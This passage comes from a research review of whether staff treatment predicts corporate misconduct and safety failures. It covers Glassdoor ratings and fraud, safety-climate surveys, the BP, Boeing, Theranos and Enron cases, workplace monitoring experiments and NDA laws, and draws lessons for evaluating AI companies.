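Employees also rate their companies anonymously on the public website Glassdoor, giving scores from one to five on aspects such as culture and senior leaders. *Corporate Culture and Financial Reporting Risk* (Ji, Rozenbaum and Welch, 2017) averaged these ratings for 3,983 listed companies from 2008 to 2015 (14,282 firm-years). It then checked which companies had faced SEC fraud enforcement over their accounts for the same year as the ratings.

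Companies with lower Glassdoor ratings were more likely to have committed fraud. In the analysis that corrects for which companies appear on the site, a one-point drop in overall job satisfaction was associated with about 50% higher odds of fraud. The controls included company size, industry, stock returns and the usual accounting signs of fraud. Adding a measure of employee benefits made little difference, so the link was not just due to complaints about pensions or profit-sharing.

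Fraud might make employees unhappy instead of the other way round, so the timing of the ratings matters. Ji and colleagues found that low ratings in the year before a fraud and in the year of the fraud were linked to enforcement, while ratings in the year after were not. Their preferred explanation, which resembles the one for injuries, is that managers who cannot reach their targets first push their staff harder, then falsify the accounts if that isn't enough. The ratings therefore had predictive value for an evaluator, since they were low before the fraud began and added information beyond the accounting data.

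This finding rests on very few frauds, however. Only about 0.1% of firm-years involved an enforcement action, or around 14 cases in this sample (between 7 and 21, allowing for rounding). Ji and colleagues found a stronger link at companies with less independent boards, but that comparison divides the same few cases into two groups. They got similar results when they used investor lawsuits instead of enforcement actions, which is somewhat reassuring.

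A second problem is that the SEC can only punish fraud it learns about. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that unhappy employees may be more willing to report their employer. If so, low ratings would predict which companies get caught, even if companies with happier employees commit just as much fraud.

Employees might give a company a low rating because managers treat them badly or because they know of wrongdoing. Makridis and Zhou, in *Firm Reputation Following Financial Misconduct*, found that the employees most likely to have private information lowered their ratings while misconduct was going on, and that these ratings helped to predict it. *Tone at the Bottom* uses the text of Glassdoor reviews to measure the risk of misconduct, on the argument that many employees often know about it. In both cases, the reviews reveal what employees know about misconduct more than how they are treated.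 Evaluators can use such reviews to help detect misconduct, but they may be weak evidence on whether harsh treatment of staff predicts it.

A non-disparagement clause could also raise a company's average rating, by discouraging the most critical former employees from posting.

### How many alarms would be false

A warning sign can be more common among companies that misbehave and still appear mostly at companies that don't. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 companies misbehave, and the sign appears at 40% of those 50 (20 companies) and 20% of the other 950 (190 companies).

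| | Misbehave | Do not misbehave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 20 | 190 | 210 |
| Sign absent | 30 | 760 | 790 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The sign flags 210 companies, of which only 20 (about 9.5%) are offenders, and it misses 30 of the 50 offenders. Its likelihood ratio is 2. A flagged company is nearly twice as likely to be an offender as a company picked at random (5%), but an evaluator who publicly accused every flagged company would be wrong more than nine times out of ten.

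The cause is the low *base rate*, the share of all companies that misbehave. Innocent companies outnumber offenders by 19 to 1, so flagging even a fairly small percentage of them produces many false alarms. The invented sign is also stronger than the real one in the Glassdoor study. In the table, flagged companies have about 2.7 times the odds of misbehaviour that other companies have, whereas a full point in Glassdoor rating changed the odds of fraud enforcement by a factor of about 1.5.

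The base rate for AI companies could be very different. If half of them had broken a safety commitment in the past two years, the same sign would raise the chance that a flagged company had broken one from 50% to 67%. An evaluator therefore has to estimate how common such conduct is before concluding much from a leaked contract or a bad review.

### From listed companies to AI companies

Of the findings in this research, the effect of pressure applies best to AI companies. A company without listed shares has no quarterly forecast to meet, but a rival's release date could create similar pressure. Raghunandan's method of comparing a company with itself also suits an industry with so few companies. An evaluator could use it to check whether staff treatment and testing worsen together before a major release. A few such episodes would not amount to a statistical test, but studying them would avoid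 the problem of comparing companies such as Google and xAI, which differ in many ways besides how they treat their staff.

These effect sizes do not carry over to AI companies. Differences of one or two percentage points are detectable only across thousands of firm-years, and they are almost no help in identifying the most careless of five companies.

Wage theft mainly affects hourly workers who may not know their rights, so within AI companies it is more relevant to tutors than to highly paid researchers. Raghunandan was surprised to find that the link between pressure and wage theft appeared in companies that reported spending on research and development and was close to zero in the rest. He suggests that wage violations are more likely to be deliberate in businesses where they would not normally occur. By the same reasoning, a staff practice that is unusual among AI companies should count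 for more as evidence.

High pay is weak evidence that a company behaves well. Raghunandan cites earlier research which found that employees were paid more, and received more stock options, while their companies were misreporting their finances. One likely reason is that employees who own shares lose money if the fraud comes out, so they have a motive not to report it. Employees who hold shares in an AI company have the same motive to stay silent.

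Stubben and Welch found that older companies used their reporting systems more actively, so a young AI company might receive few hotline reports only because its hotline is new and few people know about it.

The largest gap is in the data on safety outcomes. Raghunandan could compare wage theft with financial misconduct because wage inspectors and the SEC had each spent decades investigating companies and publishing their findings. No agency has inspected AI companies' safety testing on that scale, so even a researcher who had every staff contract and complaint would lack a comparable list of safety failures.

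## Safety-culture surveys and accident investigations in hazardous industries

Nuclear plants, refineries and building sites have long safety records, which AI companies lack. Researchers have compared these records with staff surveys about their employer. After disasters, investigators have also read companies' internal documents and questioned their employees. This evidence is closer to AI safety than the research on unpaid wages and fraud, because it concerns organisations that do dangerous work.

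### How researchers measure safety climate

*Safety climate* is what staff say in surveys about how seriously their organisation takes safety and whether they can speak up. *Safety culture* is a broader term for the shared beliefs and habits behind those answers, although many researchers use the two terms interchangeably.

Researchers usually measure safety culture by asking staff how far they agree with a list of statements. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) describes a survey of US nuclear plants that used 60 statements, including "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" and one about not being afraid to report a mistake to a supervisor. The researchers checked that people at the same plant tended to agree with one another, then averaged the answers for each plant. Such a score reflects how staff think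 their company responds to concerns. It includes little about monitoring and doesn't cover agreements staff have signed.

Safety-climate questionnaires differ in what they measure. A review of 56 articles on construction, co-written by Goldenhar, found that researchers commonly define safety climate as perceptions but disagree about what those perceptions are of. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, had four experts examine 29 questionnaires and found that many included questions on other subjects, most often how risky the job was. Someone on an oil rig can truthfully call the job dangerous even if the employer is very careful. Because dangerous jobs cause more injuries, such questions make a questionnaire look better at tracking safety management than it is. For the same reason, *The relationship between safety climate and injury rates across industries* (2006)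 criticised earlier studies for rarely accounting for differences in hazard between industries.

### How well climate predicts injuries

*Workplace safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others. It covers 90 samples and studies of factors associated with accidents at work. It reports correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no relationship. A negative correlation here means that a better safety climate went with fewer accidents.

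The correlation between safety climate and accidents was −0.39 across groups, such as crews or whole sites, but only −0.14 across individuals. One person's view of an employer depends partly on temperament and luck, which tend to cancel out in a group average. An evaluator who talks to two unhappy employees may therefore learn much less than one who surveys the whole staff.

Christian and colleagues found a stronger link between safety climate and accidents when the accident figures came from medical or official records (a correlation of −0.42 for groups) than when they came from staff themselves (−0.21), although only two group studies used staff reports. This suggests that the link doesn't arise just because people in a bad mood both criticise their employer and remember more accidents. Christian and colleagues also found more accidents in groups under greater work pressure, with a correlation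 of 0.33 across three studies. That fits the finding that injuries rise when companies strain to meet earnings forecasts.

Many studies measure safety climate after the injuries it is supposed to predict. For example, *Association between safety climate, safety participation, safety compliance, and occupational injuries* describes interviews with 1,203 Ethiopian construction workers in 2023. Those who reported a poor climate had about 50% higher odds of having been injured in the previous twelve months. But the injuries may have lowered the ratings, since a worker who has been hurt has good reason to think less of the site's safety.

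Beus and colleagues separated the studies by whether the injuries or the survey came first. In ten samples where the injuries came first, their correlation with the group's later safety climate was −0.29. In eleven where the survey came first, the correlation between climate and later injuries was −0.24. Injuries predicted climate slightly better than climate predicted injuries, but the difference is small and these samples contained only a few hundred groups in total. An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke found climate to be the better predictor, though Beus and colleagues point out that it mixed results for individuals with results for groups. Injuries and safety climate probably affect each other. If an evaluator surveys staff soon after a serious incident, the responses will partly reflect the incident.

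Staff's views of their managers' commitment to safety predicted injuries better than safety climate as a whole. Where staff thought managers were more committed, fewer injuries followed (a correlation of −0.30), and this was the only part of climate consistently linked with later injuries across studies. For climate as a whole, the results varied so much that the true correlation could be close to zero, or even positive, in some settings. Predictions also weakened as researchers counted injuries over a longer period, which suggests that survey results go out of date.

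A correlation of −0.24 is not much help in judging a single workplace. Suppose an evaluator divides workplaces into a better and a worse half for climate, and later divides them again by injuries. If both measures follow a bell curve, the chance that a workplace in the worse half for climate ends up in the worse half for injuries is

½ + arcsin(0.24) ÷ π ≈ 58%.

A coin toss would give 50%. This also means that a poor climate appears in about 58% of the high-injury workplaces and 42% of the low-injury ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. That figure is rough because injury counts seldom follow a bell curve, but it is well below the ratio of 3 in the invented example of threats to vested equity.

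### Nuclear plants

All these studies count injuries to staff. A nuclear plant can also endanger people who live nearby, which makes it a better comparison for an AI company. In the summer of 2010, Morrow and colleagues surveyed 2,876 people at 63 sites, or 97% of the operating nuclear plants in the United States. They compared each site's average survey score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and 2011. Differences in hazard matter less here than in a comparison of, say, shops with steel mills, because every site was in the same industry and answered to the same regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

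The table gives some of the correlations for the overall culture score and for the part of the survey on willingness to raise concerns. An asterisk marks statistically significant correlations, which chance alone would seldom produce.

| Measure of performance | Overall score, 2010 | Overall score, 2011 | Raising concerns, 2010 | Raising concerns, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* | −0.29* | −0.31* |
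| Safety allegations made to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* | −0.16 | −0.38* |
| Inspection findings about failures to identify and fix problems | −0.37* | −0.27* | −0.24 | −0.18 |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* | −0.31* | −0.24 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 | −0.37* | −0.16 |
| Staff injury rate | 0.01 | −0.25 | −0.04 | −0.21 |

Sites with better scores had fewer emergency shutdowns in both the year of the survey and the year after. They also tended to need less oversight from the regulator in the year after, although this link was not significant in the survey year. Morrow and colleagues suggest that low scores may reflect growing problems that the regulator responds to only later, which would mean that staff knew about the problems before inspectors acted on them.

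This is the section's best evidence that staff surveys can reveal something about an organisation's wider safety conduct, but it does not show that they improve a forecast. Morrow and colleagues did not test whether the 2010 survey improved on a forecast made from the 2010 performance record alone. They call their findings exploratory and say that a single survey cannot establish cause and effect.

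Sites with poor survey scores had more allegations made to the regulator. The number of allegations correlated most strongly with scores for "questioning attitude", which includes whether staff promptly report conditions that could affect safety (−0.41 in 2010 and −0.48 in 2011). In the research on listed companies, by contrast, heavier use of internal hotlines was associated with fewer lawsuits. The two results are compatible, because staff who trust their managers can report a problem internally, while those who don't may go to the authorities instead. A complaint to an outside body may therefore be a worse sign than the same complaint to a manager, although staff have to feel safe enough to make either.

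The overall score had no significant relationship with the staff injury rate in either year. Most climate research relies on injuries as its outcome, but here they seemed to be the measure least connected with how well the plant was run.

### Why better-run workplaces may record more errors

Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of a 1996 paper by the management researcher Amy Edmondson, describes how she found more recorded drug errors in hospital units with better leadership and teamwork, the reverse of what she had expected. In the early 1990s, trained investigators spent six months looking for drug errors in eight units of two teaching hospitals by checking patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. Their counts ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. Units whose members rated their nurse manager more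 highly as a coach tended to have more recorded errors, with a correlation of 0.74.

Edmondson's explanation was that these units were more willing to report their errors. Three further results support it:

- Errors that investigators knew about only because staff had volunteered them had a correlation of 0.79 with the manager's coaching. For errors that investigators also found in the charts, it was 0.31 and not statistically significant.
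- Harmful drug reactions that nobody could have prevented, and so had no reason to hide, showed no relationship with leadership.
- A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, watched each unit at work and ranked the eight by how openly they discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, apart from one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

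These correlations are imprecise because they come from only eight units. Edmondson also warned that she could not use her data to separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected. She could say that the error counts were a poor guide to which units were safest, but not whether the open units were safer.

In a 2008 study of construction companies, Tahira Probst and colleagues measured the missing reports more directly. US law requires employers to keep a log of work injuries. Probst's team compared the logs of 37 companies building a large semiconductor factory with the injuries reported to the project's insurance programme, as Moore, Cigularov and colleagues (2013) explain in *Construction Workers’ Reasons for Not Reporting Work-Related Injuries*. According to *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, companies with a poor safety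 climate left out 81% of the injuries that belonged in the log, while companies with a good one left out 47%.

If two such companies each have 100 injuries, the one with the good climate logs 53 and the one with the poor climate logs 19. An outsider who trusts the logs will think the poor-climate company is almost three times as safe. That company would need about 280 injuries to log as many as the other.

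This result bears on external safety conduct because the log is an official record that the company must keep, and somebody had already reported the missing injuries to the insurance programme. Companies whose staff thought less of their safety management also kept less accurate safety records. The figures do not show whether companies left injuries out deliberately or through carelessness, and even the better-rated companies failed to record nearly half of their injuries.

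Workers themselves also fail to report some injuries. Moore and colleagues surveyed 135 unionised plumbers and pipe workers, of whom 36 had at some point not reported an injury. Of these, 72% said the injury was small, 25% feared that contractors would not hire them again if they filed a claim, and 8% expected management to retaliate. Only 22% of recipients returned the questionnaire, so the percentages are rough. The immediate boss may matter more than the organisation. In *Organizational Safety Climate and Supervisor Safety Enforcement*, Probst (2015) surveyed 1,238 employees of 33 organisations and found that how supervisors enforced safety predicted unreported accidents more consistently than the organisation's safety climate did.

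Research on nurses helps to show which aspects of staff treatment affect reporting. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* examines incidents such as needle injuries, which can transmit disease. Underreporting was lower where there was a better safety climate or more *psychological safety*, the feeling that one can speak up without being punished or humiliated. Nurses without permanent contracts were 30% more likely to leave exposures unreported. But once the researchers accounted for these and other factors, how well supported nurses felt by their organisation in general made no difference. If AI companies are similar, an evaluator should look more at how a company treats people who report problems than at whether staff like working there.

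Edmondson's comparison of volunteered errors with those found in the charts also suggests a way round the reporting problem. An evaluator can give more weight to failures that would come to light even if the organisation didn't disclose them. For an AI company, these might include faults that outside researchers find in a released model.

### What an investigation can show after a disaster

Surveys cover many organisations in little depth, while an accident investigation examines one closely, sometimes with the legal power to demand documents and testimony. Investigators can establish who knew about a danger, whom they told and what happened next. That kind of evidence is needed to decide whether fear stopped a warning or managers received it and carried on.

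But investigators already know the outcome, which makes them prone to *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows that it happened. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure historical conflict and asked how likely each of several outcomes had been. Those he told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than those he did not tell, even when he asked them to ignore that information. Similarly, a complaint that looks like a clear warning to an investigator reading old emails after an explosion may have been one of hundreds that week.

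Investigators also rarely examine similar companies that had no disaster. They often blame culture for accidents. Morrow and colleagues list five major accidents between 2005 and 2011 where they did, including the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident. The National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes Japan's weak nuclear safety culture as an important contributing factor, although its committee had no explicit instruction to consider safety culture. That may well be right, but to use weak culture as a warning sign, an evaluator also needs to know how common it is at similar companies that had no disaster.

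Suppose investigators find fear of retaliation at 90% of companies that have had a disaster. If 80% of similar companies without a disaster have it too, the likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 80, or about 1.1. If 30% have it, the ratio is 3. The investigations provide only the first percentage, so they aren't enough to establish whether fear of retaliation is a strong warning sign or a useless one.

Evidence recorded before an accident is more trustworthy, since the outcome could not have influenced it. But investigators choose it from many documents because of what happened later.

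### BP Texas City

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured about 180 people. BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, to examine safety at its five US refineries.

The Baker panel's 2007 report distinguished between *personal safety*, which covers accidents such as falls and vehicle collisions, and *process safety*, which covers leaks, fires and explosions. BP had worked hard on personal safety, and its injury rates had improved. The panel concluded that BP had mistaken this improvement for a sign that it was also controlling its major hazards. Precautions such as wearing a hard hat and holding the handrail do not stop a tower from overfilling with flammable liquid. In the nuclear survey, injury rates were likewise unrelated to the overall culture score.

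An AI company could make a similar mistake. It might have an excellent record on the small failures it counts every day, such as offensive chatbot answers, and take this as evidence that it could control a model capable of breaking into computer systems.

Workers at the Texas City refinery saw its safety differently from what the injury statistics suggested. Shortly before the explosion, consultants working for the refinery surveyed and interviewed its staff. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's 2007 investigation report, they found that workers were exceptionally afraid of a catastrophic accident, the kind that then occurred, and believed that managers rewarded production and staying within budget above anything else.

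The Baker panel, unusually, also looked at refineries where no such disaster had occurred. It surveyed staff at all five refineries and found significant problems with process safety culture at all of them, although some were much better than others. A poor culture was therefore not enough to identify the refinery that exploded. It may still have been a sign of higher risk, since a badly run refinery can go for decades without a major explosion, but five sites belonging to one company are too few to tell.

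### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after receiving false readings from a single sensor. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its findings in 2020, in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*.

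The committee described heavy pressure at Boeing to compete with a new Airbus model, keep to the schedule and spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators. It also found that Boeing had withheld important information. Boeing's test data showed that if pilots took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated wrongly, the result could be catastrophic, and the committee found no evidence that Boeing had reported this to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation. Boeing also learned in 2017 that the light warning pilots that sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft, but it told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the first crash.

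Boeing's treatment of one group of staff was directly connected to what the regulator knew. The FAA delegates much of its checking to the manufacturer's own employees, who are supposed to act on the FAA's behalf. In a 2016 internal survey that a whistleblower gave to the committee, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. When such an employee keeps quiet, the regulator loses information, whatever the company says officially. Staff at an AI company who deal with outside evaluators have a similar role, though usually without any formal duty to the government.

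The survey predates both crashes, so it is stronger evidence than what people recalled afterwards. But the committee had no equivalent figure for Airbus. Morrison and Milliken's interviews also suggest that such worries are common in many organisations, so the 29% figure may be less alarming than it sounds.

The best-known warning that Boeing ignored was also not about the main causes of the crashes. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the 737, urged the head of the programme to stop production because exhausted staff were making mistakes, but Boeing did not stop. The committee traced the crashes mainly to the design of MCAS and to what Boeing had told the FAA and pilots about it. Boeing's response to Pierson is therefore better evidence that it put its schedule first than that listening to him would have prevented the crashes.

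After the crashes, Congress required the FAA to set up an expert panel on Boeing's safety culture. The panel reported in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews. It found a disconnect between senior management and the rest of the workforce on safety, and some staff doubted that the company's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the unit that works on the FAA's behalf, which made interference harder, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and whom to lay off first. A new policy against retaliation is therefore weak evidence of change if the same managers still control people's salaries.

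The experts started work in 2023, before a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. This timing makes the case somewhat more persuasive as a forecast. But the company's planes had already been in two fatal crashes, and anyone who knew about those had reason to worry without interviewing the staff.

### Theranos and Enron

Theranos, a US start-up, claimed to run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. The journalist John Carreyrou, who exposed the company in 2015, describes its treatment of staff in *Bad Blood* (2018). Managers monitored employees' emails, kept departments from discussing their work with one another, and had people sign strict confidentiality agreements. When Tyler Shultz, an employee, questioned the accuracy of the tests in 2014, the company's president sent him a scornful reply, and he resigned. Theranos later suspected him of talking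 to Carreyrou. Its lawyers threatened to sue him, and private investigators followed him. The company also threatened legal action against Erika Cheung, another former laboratory worker, but she wrote to the federal regulator of laboratories, whose inspectors found that the company's practices put patients in immediate jeopardy.

The Theranos case closely fits the concealment explanation. Theranos directed its harshest measures at people who knew the tests were unreliable, when they were likely to tell someone. The company said its secrecy protected its inventions, but that could not justify silencing people who said its tests were inaccurate.

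However, an outsider would have struggled to use these signs in time. The threats helped hide how the company treated its staff, and by the time the threats became public, the doubts about the tests were public too. Carreyrou also reports that when critical reviews appeared on Glassdoor, the company's president had human resources staff post favourable ones. Average ratings on such sites can therefore be most misleading for the companies with the most to hide.

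In 2000 *Fortune* named Enron, an energy trading company, one of the 100 best companies to work for in America. It went bankrupt in December 2001, after investors learned that it had used a network of partnerships to hide debts and inflate its profits. Its popularity with staff was a poor guide to its honesty. Many employees owned shares, which gave them a reason to be content while the price was rising.

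Enron's handling of dissent was more revealing. It graded employees against one another twice a year and pushed out many of those at the bottom, which made it risky to annoy a powerful colleague. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice-president, warned the chairman, Kenneth Lay, that the company might collapse in accounting scandals. Within days, a lawyer at an outside firm advised Enron on the legal risks of dismissing her, noting that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers. She kept her job, but congressional investigators made the advice public only in 2002, too late for it to serve as a warning.

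An organisation can also treat its own staff poorly while doing its safety work well. In *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, the Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), a campaigning organisation, credited the NRC with having done an admirable job for decades of ensuring that nuclear plant workers could raise safety concerns. Yet surveys of the NRC's own employees showed that an unacceptably high percentage feared reprisals. A regulator has no product to sell or rivals to beat, so poor treatment of its staff may be less likely to affect its work than it would at a company. Still, an evaluator who saw only the NRC's staff surveys might have wrongly expected it to do a poor job of ensuring that plant workers could raise concerns.

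## Experiments on monitoring and laws limiting non-disclosure agreements

Surveys and accident reports seldom show whether changing a staff practice would change anything else. To find out, researchers need the practice to change for some people and not others, for reasons unrelated to how well the employer already behaved. They have studied monitoring by running experiments and by following workplaces as companies installed new software, and they have studied NDAs and retaliation by using changes in the law.

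### Whether monitoring makes people more honest

In *Stripped of agency*, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023) examined whether monitoring makes employees more likely to break rules. They first surveyed more than 100 US employees, some of whom were monitored at work. The monitored employees were substantially more likely to disregard instructions, take unapproved breaks, damage property, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. But employers may install monitoring because their staff already break rules, so the survey could not show whether monitoring caused the rule-breaking.

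The researchers then ran an experiment in which they gave another 200 US employees a series of tasks and an opportunity to cheat. They told half of them that they would be working under electronic surveillance, and that half cheated more. Since the researchers decided who received the warning, earlier rule-breaking cannot explain the difference.

The researchers' summary, *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (2022), attributes the effect to a weaker sense of responsibility. Monitored participants more often said that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behavior. Someone who thinks this way may assume that anything the surveillance doesn't stop is acceptable. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect, because people who have cheated have a reason to blame someone else.

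The researchers also varied how respectfully the administrator treated participants and whether they received the promised cash reward. Monitored participants who felt fairly treated were less likely to cheat. The effect of surveillance can therefore depend on how an employer otherwise treats people.

Monitoring had the opposite effect in a study of real workplaces. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) followed 392 restaurants, belonging to five companies, that installed software to search sales records for signs of theft by staff. The restaurants adopted it at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had just installed it with those that had not yet done so. Theft fell and productivity rose, mainly because existing employees changed their behaviour rather than because restaurants replaced them. Revenue increased by about 7%, according to WashU's *IT monitoring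 effective in deterring restaurant fraud*, which makes it less likely that staff had switched to kinds of theft the software missed.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) found that monitoring without an explicit purpose did not improve performance. Workers had more positive attitudes when employers monitored them openly and less invasively, but monitoring was associated with more stress regardless of its form.

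The purpose of the monitoring probably explains much of the disagreement. The restaurant software looked for one offence, and staff could expect trouble if it caught them. Thiel and colleagues accept that monitoring can work in such cases, such as when shop workers know they will lose their jobs if a camera records them stealing. They expect it to do more harm where employers must rely on people's consciences. Explaining the monitoring may also help. They cite a survey in which employees' acceptance of monitoring rose by about 70% when its scope and purpose were explained. But people can accept monitoring and still cheat, and neither the experiment nor the restaurant study compared targeted monitoring with general surveillance in the same workplace.

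Much of the safety work at an AI company depends on conscience in this sense. Software can record who copied a model's weights, but it can't easily detect that an engineer stopped looking for faults as soon as a model passed its test. These studies therefore give some support to logging access to model weights, which has a specific security purpose, but less to recording everything on a worker's screen, as xAI required of its tutors.

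Even this comparison is limited, because the misconduct in these studies mostly harmed the employer. Managers want waiters to stop stealing, but a manager with a release date to meet may be happy for engineers to cut a test short.

### What people disclosed once the law allowed it

About 57% of US workers have signed an NDA, and 88% of companies use them for at least some staff, according to research cited by Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022) in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*. They count non-disparagement clauses as NDAs because employers often put both in the same contract. To find out what these contracts suppress, they studied three states that stopped employers from using them to hide unlawful conduct at work.

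| State | In force from | What staff could now disclose | Did it apply to contracts already signed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2019 | Any unlawful act in the workplace | Yes |
| New Jersey | March 2019 | Claims of discrimination, retaliation or harassment | No |
| Illinois | January 2020 | Alleged unlawful employment practices | No |

Sockin and colleagues studied how Glassdoor reviews changed from 2015 to 2021, using more than 3.6 million reviews. They also compared industries, because a simple comparison of California before and after its law would have been misleading. The state introduced other measures against harassment at about the same time, and these might have improved workplaces. In professional and technical services, 70% of workers had signed an NDA, compared with 41% in construction. If the new laws freed people to speak, ratings should have fallen most in the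 industries where NDAs were most common.

Suppose, to take invented figures, that average ratings in California fell by 0.20 stars in an industry with many NDAs and by 0.08 in one with few. Taking the difference, 0.12, removes anything that affected the whole state equally. If ratings in the first industry also fell by 0.02 more than in the second in states without a new law, that part reflects a national trend. The estimated effect of the law is then

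(0.20 − 0.08) − 0.02 = 0.10 stars.

The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) reports that the average rating fell by about 6%, or roughly a fifth of a star. The section of the review on a job's disadvantages grew about 8% longer, while the section on its advantages did not change in length. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%. The 2022 draft reported such words in only about 1.9% of reviews, so a 24% rise would bring the share to about 2.4%.

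Two further results in the draft suggest that people had been holding back criticism. Those who reviewed more than one employer gave lower ratings once the laws applied, so the decline did not come only from a new group of unhappy reviewers. People who wrote negative reviews also became about 23% less likely to hide their job title, presumably because they were less afraid that their employer would identify and punish them.

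Complaints to the authorities may have risen as well. Sockin and colleagues estimate that sexual harassment charges filed with the federal equal employment agency increased by 26%. They also estimate a 43% increase in complaints that led to workplace safety inspections, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The pandemic began soon after the laws took effect and gave workers new reasons to complain about safety.

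The fall in ratings probably understates how much criticism these agreements suppress. Glassdoor reviews are anonymous, so some people were already willing to break their agreements there. Many workers may not have known about the new laws, which covered only disclosures about unlawful conduct.

However, the limits on NDAs may not explain all of these results, because the laws also strengthened protection against retaliation and followed the #MeToo movement, when newspapers were writing a lot about NDAs. Sockin and colleagues estimate that news coverage accounts for 20–30% of the changes they found in ratings and concealment. An AI company that removed a gag clause without protecting staff from retaliation might therefore hear less from them than these results suggest.

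### How much to read into silence

The Upjohn Institute reports that ratings fell mainly at companies that already had low ratings, and that the gap between better and worse employers widened. Restrictive contracts had apparently made bad employers look more like good ones. Silence from staff is therefore less reassuring when they have signed such a contract.

If, without a gag clause, staff at 60% of careless companies and 20% of careful ones would complain publicly in a given year, then 40% of careless companies and 80% of careful ones would have no public complaints, a likelihood ratio of 0.5. If a gag clause prevented three-quarters of the complaints at both kinds of company, those figures would rise to 85% and 95%, a ratio of about 0.9. An evaluator who started at even odds would put the chance that a company with no complaints is careless at 33% without the clause and 47% with it, so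 under the clause a year without complaints would be almost no evidence that a company is careful.

Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, found that state laws weakening NDAs also led the business press to publish more about companies in those states, especially about legal issues and corporate social responsibility. The articles were more negative and caused larger market reactions. The increase was mostly in coverage of companies with large workforces and high media visibility. Frontier AI companies are visible, but some employ far fewer people, so reporters have fewer potential sources.

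### Whether employers behaved better

Employers might fix problems if their staff are free to talk about them. Cheng, Li and Yang (2025), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, found that whistleblowers prompted more safety inspections in states that restricted NDAs, and that reported violations rose. Injuries then fell at the inspected sites but rose at the same companies' sites in states without such a law. Perhaps the companies moved dangerous work, or the people who manage it, between states.

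*Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, an early draft by deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), covers 13 states that restricted NDAs between 2018 and 2020 and reports fewer injuries, safety violations and breaches of employment law in those states. The fall in violations seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, but the two findings could both be true if inspectors find more violations at first and companies then commit fewer.

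The size of the improvement is uncertain. deHaan and colleagues compared each company's sites in the affected states with its sites elsewhere. If injuries rose at those other sites, as Cheng and colleagues found, the comparison would make the improvement look larger than it was. deHaan and colleagues also counted total injuries rather than injuries per hour worked. Hours fell, so some of the reduction may reflect people working less.

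The possible shift between sites matters for AI companies because their staff work under different laws and contracts. A Californian law does not protect the Google DeepMind employees in London who object to their non-disparagement clause, and it may not protect a contractor abroad who tests models. An evaluator who sees conditions improve for one group of staff should check whether the company has moved the work to another group.

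### When losing a job costs less

Fear of dismissal can keep employees quiet even when no contract does. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos's *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2020) examines large increases in unemployment benefits and finds that employees make more safety complaints when benefits are higher. The increases made dismissal less costly for employees without changing their contracts or their managers' attitudes.

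Violations and penalties rose along with the complaints, which suggests that many of the new complaints were about real problems. The effect occurred mainly at companies where retaliation was more likely, as indicated by signs such as poor employee relations and weak internal controls. If two companies have equally few complaints, the one more likely to retaliate probably has more unreported problems.

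Higher unemployment benefits would make little difference to a leading AI researcher, who can often find another well-paid job quickly, though they might matter more to a tutor. Losing vested equity may hurt the researcher more than losing the job. The study did not test threats to take away equity, but by the same reasoning, such threats could silence people who do not fear an ordinary dismissal.

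Employees also need to think that a report will achieve something. In *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Leonelli (2025) note that employees often don't know about regulators' whistleblowing programmes or are unsure whether anyone will investigate. According to deHaan and colleagues, Heese and Leonelli found that tips about similar workplaces increased after regulators issued press releases. Even if their managers would not punish them, staff at an AI company might stay silent because they have never seen a regulator act on a report like theirs.

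### From disclosure to public safety

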